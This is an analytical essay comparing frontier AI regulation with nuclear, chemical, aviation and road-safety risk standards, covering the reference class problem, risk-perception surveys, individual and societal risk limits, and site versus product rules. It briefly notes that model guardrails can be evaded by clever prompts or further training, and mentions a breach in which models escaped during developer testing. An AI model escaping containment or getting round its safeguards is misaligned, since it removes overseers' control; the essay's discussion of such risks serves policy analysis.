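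| Case | Strictest rules applied to | Fixed site | Measurable hazard | Accident record | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | Wiring, fittings, street cables | Building or street | Voltage and current | Many small fires and electrocutions | None |
| Steam | Boilers | Mill or registered boat | Pressure | Many explosions, a few killing over 100 | None |
| Software | Aircraft, reactors, medical machines | The machine it controls | None, so engineers rate the worst outcome | Many failures, few known deaths | Some critical uses only |
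| Nuclear power | Reactors | Yes | Radioactive material | Five large core melts worldwide | United States, 1986, as a goal |
| Chemicals | Sites above a set tonnage | Yes | Tonnes | Many releases, few disasters | Britain, 2001, for large accidents; none in the United States |
| Frontier AI | Models above a set amount of compute | Only while the developer keeps the model | Training compute, loosely | Everyday failures, a few near-misses | None |

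The NRC's safety goals came 29 years after the first full-scale American reactor, and HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people came 27 years after the Flixborough explosion. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, so it is not surprising that AI has no such limit yet.

The regulators who did choose numbers started from an existing record. Aviation authorities divided the known crash rate of large aircraft by a thousand, HSE used deaths at work and on the roads, and the NRC used the ordinary American accident rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, like the one that produced aviation's one in a billion. But it notes that in emergency response, clinical triage and split-second collision avoidance, where people used to act on instinct, nobody has an accident record or an agreed failure rate to start from. AI regulators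 would have to agree on the starting figure as well as the acceptable rate.

A fixed site gives a regulator a place to inspect, an operator to hold responsible and a limited group of neighbours to protect. A measurable hazard lets the regulator identify which sites need attention before anything goes wrong, and an accident record shows whether the rules work. Reactors have a site and a measurable hazard but few accidents to learn from. Household wiring had no single site, but it caused enough small fires for insurers to learn what to forbid. Regulators of the most capable AI models are at a disadvantage on all three counts, at least for catastrophes.

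*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI. Kapoor had objected that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, none of which apply to AI. The paper replies that it means civilian power stations. This answers only part of the objection, because a power station also has physical constraints, including tonnes of fuel and a concrete building around the reactor. The parallel is much better for compensation, the paper's main subject, since one accident in either industry could cost more than the operator could pay.

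Regulators in the older industries could also single out the dangerous part, as when an inspector condemned a boiler but left the engine alone. In an AI model, the abilities to explain how a vaccine works and how a virus might evade it come from the same parameters. A developer can train the model to refuse the second request, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes virtually all such guardrails as unreliable, because users could get around them with clever prompts or remove them by training the model further.

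### One case, many classes

A 50-year-old woman smokes and runs marathons. An insurer will calculate a higher chance of her dying this year if it classes her with smokers than if it classes her with women her age, and a lower chance if it classes her with marathon runners. She belongs to all three classes, and nothing about her makes one of them the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but that doesn't help an insurer that has good figures for smokers and for marathon runners but none for people who are both.

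Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every definition of probability that gives useful guidance, not only the frequency definition, as many philosophers had thought. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then a probability gives nobody else a reason to act on it. If beliefs have to fit the evidence, the believer must decide which past cases count as evidence. A chief executive who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% therefore doesn't escape the problem by calling the number a personal judgement.

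Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a class. The runner then has one risk as a smoker and another as a marathon runner, and there is no further fact about which is her real risk. He concedes that this doesn't tell her which risk to plan by.

The choice of comparison also changes estimates of AI risk. Suppose ten companies build frontier models, and a regulator wants to know how often to expect a severe accident. If the companies are like power reactors, which have suffered a large core melt about once in 4,000 reactor-years, the regulator should expect one about every 400 years. If they are like the American sites in the EPA's chemical programme, none of which killed 100 people in some 260,000 site-years, the rate is probably less than once in 9,000 years. If they are like ordinary software companies, it is once every few years. The meaning of "severe accident" also depends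 on the comparison, since a core melt may kill nobody and a software failure may ground half the world's airlines.

An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it prices many policies. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps to mitigate the problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small. For example, an insurer can check whether its forecasts came true among smokers and among runners, and correct them where they didn't. The paper adds that such tools can't solve the problem for an individual case. An AI catastrophe would be an individual case, but a hospital that uses a model on 100,000 patients can get a good estimate of how often the model makes ordinary errors.

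Choosing a standard raises a similar problem. A model that sorts emergency patients can be compared with medical devices, with other software, or with the nurses who did the job before. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers use a mixture of baselines, including human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Suppose that a nurse and a model each miss one serious case in 50. A thousand nurses will miss different cases, while a thousand hospitals with the same model may all miss the same illness in the same week. Each patient faces the same chance of a missed case, but the risk of many patients being missed at once is higher with the model.

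Someone choosing a standard has an advantage over someone making a prediction, because they can ask why society held the older technology to its standard and whether that reason applies to the new one.

### Why people tolerate similar risks differently

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried in 1969 to work out those reasons from accident statistics. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that he concluded that the risk people accept is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit, and that they tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from equally useful involuntary ones.

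Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions and in 1978 published a study that asked people directly. The 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, considered 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, skiing, vaccinations, handguns, nuclear power and other electric power. Some participants judged the total benefit of each to society and the others judged the risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could acceptably be. Finally, they rated each risk on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary it was and how much people dreaded it.

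Nuclear power got the highest risk score, 250, and other electric power got the highest benefit score, 274. Across the whole list, risk and benefit were largely unrelated. Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, and only a tenth were that it could be riskier. When participants adjusted each risk to a level they would accept, they accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had predicted, but the correlation was weak, at 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other.

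The nine scales largely reduced to two underlying factors. One was dread, which covered risks that are fatal and kill many people at once. The other was how new, delayed and poorly understood the risk was. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The new participants put the 30 items in much the same order of risk and benefit. Their average ratings show how differently people regarded two ways of making the same product:

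| Scale from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Other electric power |
|---|---|---|
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Evokes dread | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| People at risk can control it | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Participants thought that scientists understood the risks of nuclear power and other electric power about equally well. Their ratings of the two differed most on dread and on the potential to kill many people at once. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, but thought other electric power was already nearly safe enough.

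In *Rating the Risks*, which describes a related survey, experts' scores closely followed the number of deaths each activity on the list caused in a year, so they rated nuclear power much less risky than the public did and other electric power riskier. Almost 40% of the lay people expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million for 100 reactors.

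The public was probably wrong about the size of a nuclear disaster, but lay people were also asking how bad the worst year could be, a reasonable question that the experts' ratings left out. Societal risk curves are designed to answer it. People who worry more about an AI-assisted epidemic than about a chatbot's bad advice are likewise thinking about the worst case.

The studies also show how much a comparison depends on how people are asked to make it. Slovic and colleagues describe work from 1980 in which people who compared hazards directly, without the nine scales, judged nuclear and other electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce electricity. It can therefore be right to compare AI with electricity because both spread through the economy, and also with reactors because both could kill many people at once. But only the second similarity has much to do with why people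 wanted reactors to be safer.

In 2013 the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. The correlations were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score but considered their current level of risk about right, while they wanted cars to be five to eight times safer. An AI company therefore can't assume that people will tolerate more risk from a product because it is useful. Both surveys also used small samples that weren't typical of the country. The surveys describe what people tolerate, which isn't always wise. Dread of reactors probably helped keep coal plants open, and coal killed far more people than nuclear power did.

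### A test with two numbers

We can calculate when it matters whether AI is compared with everyday risks or with reactors. Let p be the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and f the share of the world's people it would kill. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk of dying in such a catastrophe is p × f.

Two figures can represent the two comparisons. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths near a reactor is a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The average risk of dying in a traffic accident in Britain was about 1 in 10,000 a year when HSE set its public limit, which is 200 times higher. Any risk that meets the nuclear goal therefore also meets the road level. If the catastrophe kills everybody, f is 1 and the limits apply directly to p. If it kills one person in a thousand, f is 0.001 and p can be a thousand times higher.

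| Share killed | Deaths | Meets both standards | Verdict depends on the comparison | Fails both standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 8 billion | p below 1 in 2 million | p from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | p above 1 in 10,000 |
| f = 0.001 | 8 million | p below 1 in 2,000 | p from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10 | p above 1 in 10 |

For extinction, the choice of comparison matters to fewer people than the debate suggests. It changes the verdict only for those who put the risk over a century between about 1 in 20,000 and about 1%. Amodei and Musk have both given figures far above that range, and anyone who accepts the 5% or 10% from the survey of AI researchers as a risk of extinction is also far above it. On those figures, AI fails even by the standard of a busy road. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million this century can accept AI even by the standard of a reactor. When people with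 such different estimates argue about electricity and nuclear plants, they disagree about the probability of extinction, and settling the comparison would change neither side's verdict.

The choice of comparison matters much more for a smaller catastrophe, such as one that kills eight million people, a little more than the official worldwide death count for Covid-19. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will contribute to a disaster of that size this century. If the risk is constant, the chance is about 1 in 450 a year. Eight million is about one in a thousand people, so the average person's risk of dying in such a disaster is about 1 in 450,000 a year. That is more than four times the nuclear goal but about one forty-fifth of the road level. Many people who follow AI closely could hold such a view, and for them the choice of comparison determines whether the risk counts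 as tolerable.

The edges of the band are less firm than the table suggests. The NRC's goal applies to each plant, while the traffic figure covers every road in the country. If the nuclear goal applied to each of ten developers separately, the total p could be ten times higher and still meet it. Britain's roads are also about four times safer now than when HSE chose its limit, so using today's figure would make the upper edge about four times stricter.

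Treating AI like nuclear power doesn't produce a single limit either. Starr's recommended range, from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in 100 million, contains the whole band for extinction. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he based the upper end on the risks of routine living that people normally accept, and set the lower end at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Both ends of his nuclear standard therefore come from risks outside the industry. Starr also estimated that people tolerate 1,000 times more risk when it is voluntary, and applying that factor would move a limit further than changing the comparison from roads to reactors does. But only the involuntary standard makes sense for a catastrophe that reaches people who have never used AI.

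The British bands allow a verdict between pass and fail. For extinction risk, HSE's tolerable band for the public runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is nearly the same range where the two comparisons disagree. A developer in that band would have to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, and people on both sides of the argument could demand this.

The lower row of the table also shows a flaw in the test. By the road standard, a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing eight million people would be barely tolerable. Society would accept a disaster on the scale of Covid about once a decade because the average person's risk would be no higher than from traffic. A regulator therefore also needs some limit on societal risk.

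### Stretching the societal limits

The British and Dutch limits for large accidents are the obvious candidates. Britain's line allows an accident with N deaths a yearly frequency of 0.01/N, and the Dutch line allows 0.001/N². For N = 8 billion they give:

- **British line:** 0.01 / 8,000,000,000, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year.
- **Dutch line:** 0.001 / 8,000,000,000², or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

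If AI had posed the maximum extinction risk allowed by the British limit since the universe began, nearly 14 billion years ago, the chance that it would have caused extinction by now would be under 2%. The Dutch limit is 80 billion times stricter. An advocate could quote either limit as the standard chemical works must meet, and the arithmetic would be correct.

These results come almost entirely from the exponent in each formula. HSE took its figure for 50 deaths from the Canvey Island decision and assumed the slope beyond that. Over the range the rule-makers had in mind, from tens of deaths to perhaps a few thousand, a wrong slope causes only limited error. At eight billion deaths, 160 million times HSE's 50, the slope determines the answer. The Dutch formula began with petroleum gas stations, where rule-makers had to consider only the surrounding streets.

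A limit this low can't guide a decision either. Russell estimates that giant asteroids cause extinctions about once in 500 million years, which would make the natural background risk about 1,600 times the British limit. A government that spent money pushing AI below that limit would be protecting people from a smaller danger than asteroids. A developer could also never demonstrate compliance, because the chance of a mistake in its safety argument would exceed the limit by many orders of magnitude.

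The formulas could also be too lenient, because they count only the people who die. Extinction would prevent every later generation from being born, and some philosophers consider that the greater part of the loss. A formula that treats the death of everybody as 160 million times as bad as the death of 50 people leaves out those future generations.

Even for ordinary accidents, Slovic and colleagues doubted that any simple function of the number of deaths could measure the harm to society. Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately but changed the whole nuclear industry, because people took it as a sign of worse to come. A weight based on deaths would have predicted almost no effect. Slovic and colleagues suggested that an accident's importance depends partly on what it reveals about future trouble. This also explains why the Hugging Face breach alarmed people although it hurt nobody.

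Yet societal limits can't be ignored, because they change the answer more than the choice of industry does. For a catastrophe that kills eight million people, the NRC's individual goal permits a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000, and the British societal line permits 1 in 800 million. These differ by a factor of 400,000, compared with 200 between reactors and roads. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that autocratic and military organisations rely too heavily on societal risk, while democracies weigh it together with individual risk. For AI, the individual limit alone is too loose for a disaster on the scale of Covid, and the extended societal lines are too strict to apply to anything. A regulator would have to choose a societal limit for very large disasters directly and defend it on its merits.

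### Site rules for models, product rules for uses

Older industries avoided much of this difficulty by regulating facilities and products separately. A nuclear station needs a licence and the lamp it powers must meet a product standard, so nobody has to decide whether electricity as a whole is safe enough. An equivalent for AI would apply rules like those for hazardous installations to developing and storing the strongest models, and would leave the products built from them to medical, aviation and consumer law.

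The site-type rules would cover a few companies. Each would test its models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, report incidents and admit inspectors. Raman and colleagues point out that aviation regulators already deal with deliberate misuse through access control, staff screening and protection against unauthorised activity. Those measures don't require an estimate of how many terrorists will attempt an attack. The Hugging Face breach also fits this part of the scheme, because the models escaped while their developer was testing them.

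On the product side, the rules would vary by use. Raman and colleagues suggest that where risk estimates are very uncertain, regulators could bar a model from high-impact uses such as healthcare or lending before the risk becomes critical. A shop could still use the same model to write advertisements.

The split can be resolved without deciding which comparison is right. Suppose, with invented costs, that the site rules cost American developers $200 million a year and cut by a quarter the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill one person in a thousand. The catastrophe would kill about 340,000 Americans, a loss of $3.4 trillion at $10 million a life. The rules would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of catastrophe without them were above about 1 in 4,000. A risk of 1 in 3,000 would meet both the nuclear goal and the road standard, but the rules would still be worth having. If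 the rules cost $20 billion a year, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 43, and the verdict would depend heavily on whether they really removed a quarter of the risk.

The obvious objection to treating AI as a hazardous installation is that a model can be copied. A reactor stays where it was built, and a tonne of chlorine can poison people only once, but a stolen model and every copy of it work as well as the original, and site rules don't cover them once they have left the site.

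Rules can still work for something that copies itself. Microbes do, and governments respond by requiring stricter laboratory controls. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody could retrieve such a virus once it had spread, so the argument for controlling it beforehand is stronger than it is for chlorine. How well this applies to AI depends on how the model gets out.

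Theft is the easiest case for the split, because guarding a model resembles guarding plutonium or a virus. The theft would happen at the site, and the rules apply to the company that failed to prevent it.

A developer that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but it can't withdraw one that people have downloaded. Suppose a hidden flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in each month that people can use the model. If the developer finds the flaw and withdraws the model after three months, the total risk is 3 in 10,000. If people have downloaded the model and use it for five years, the risk is about 60 in 10,000, twenty times as high. The split therefore has to treat the release of a downloadable model as the moment when the hazard leaves the site, and apply its strictest test then. Raman and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as stopping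 open release at about half the ability of a human expert. They also reject the defence that a new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

The objection to site rules is strongest when a rival develops an equally capable model independently. A rival in another country may publish such a model, and no inspector in California could stop that. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so site rules in one country can delay public access by no more than that. But the delay recurs with each new model, so defenders would always have some time with the latest abilities before everyone else did. That time is very useful for software, which companies can repair in weeks, but less so for biology, where developing a vaccine and building enough factories to make it can take longer than the gap lasts.

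A hosted model also makes it harder to separate the site from the use. Nobody who wants help with a weapon declares that use to a regulator, so no product rule will stop the request. The site rules would have to cover what the developer's servers send out, just as a chemical works is responsible for gas that drifts over its fence. The developer can see and block requests to a hosted model, but not requests to a downloaded copy.

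Product rules also have a gap, because they are applied to one use at a time. A hospital can show that its model meets the medical standard, a bank can do the same for lending and a water company for its pumps, and all three may have bought the same model with the same undiscovered flaw. No single regulator would see the combined risk. The EU has a rough way of catching this, which is to let the Commission designate a model partly on its number of business users. A model could therefore need site-type rules simply because so many ordinary products depend on it.
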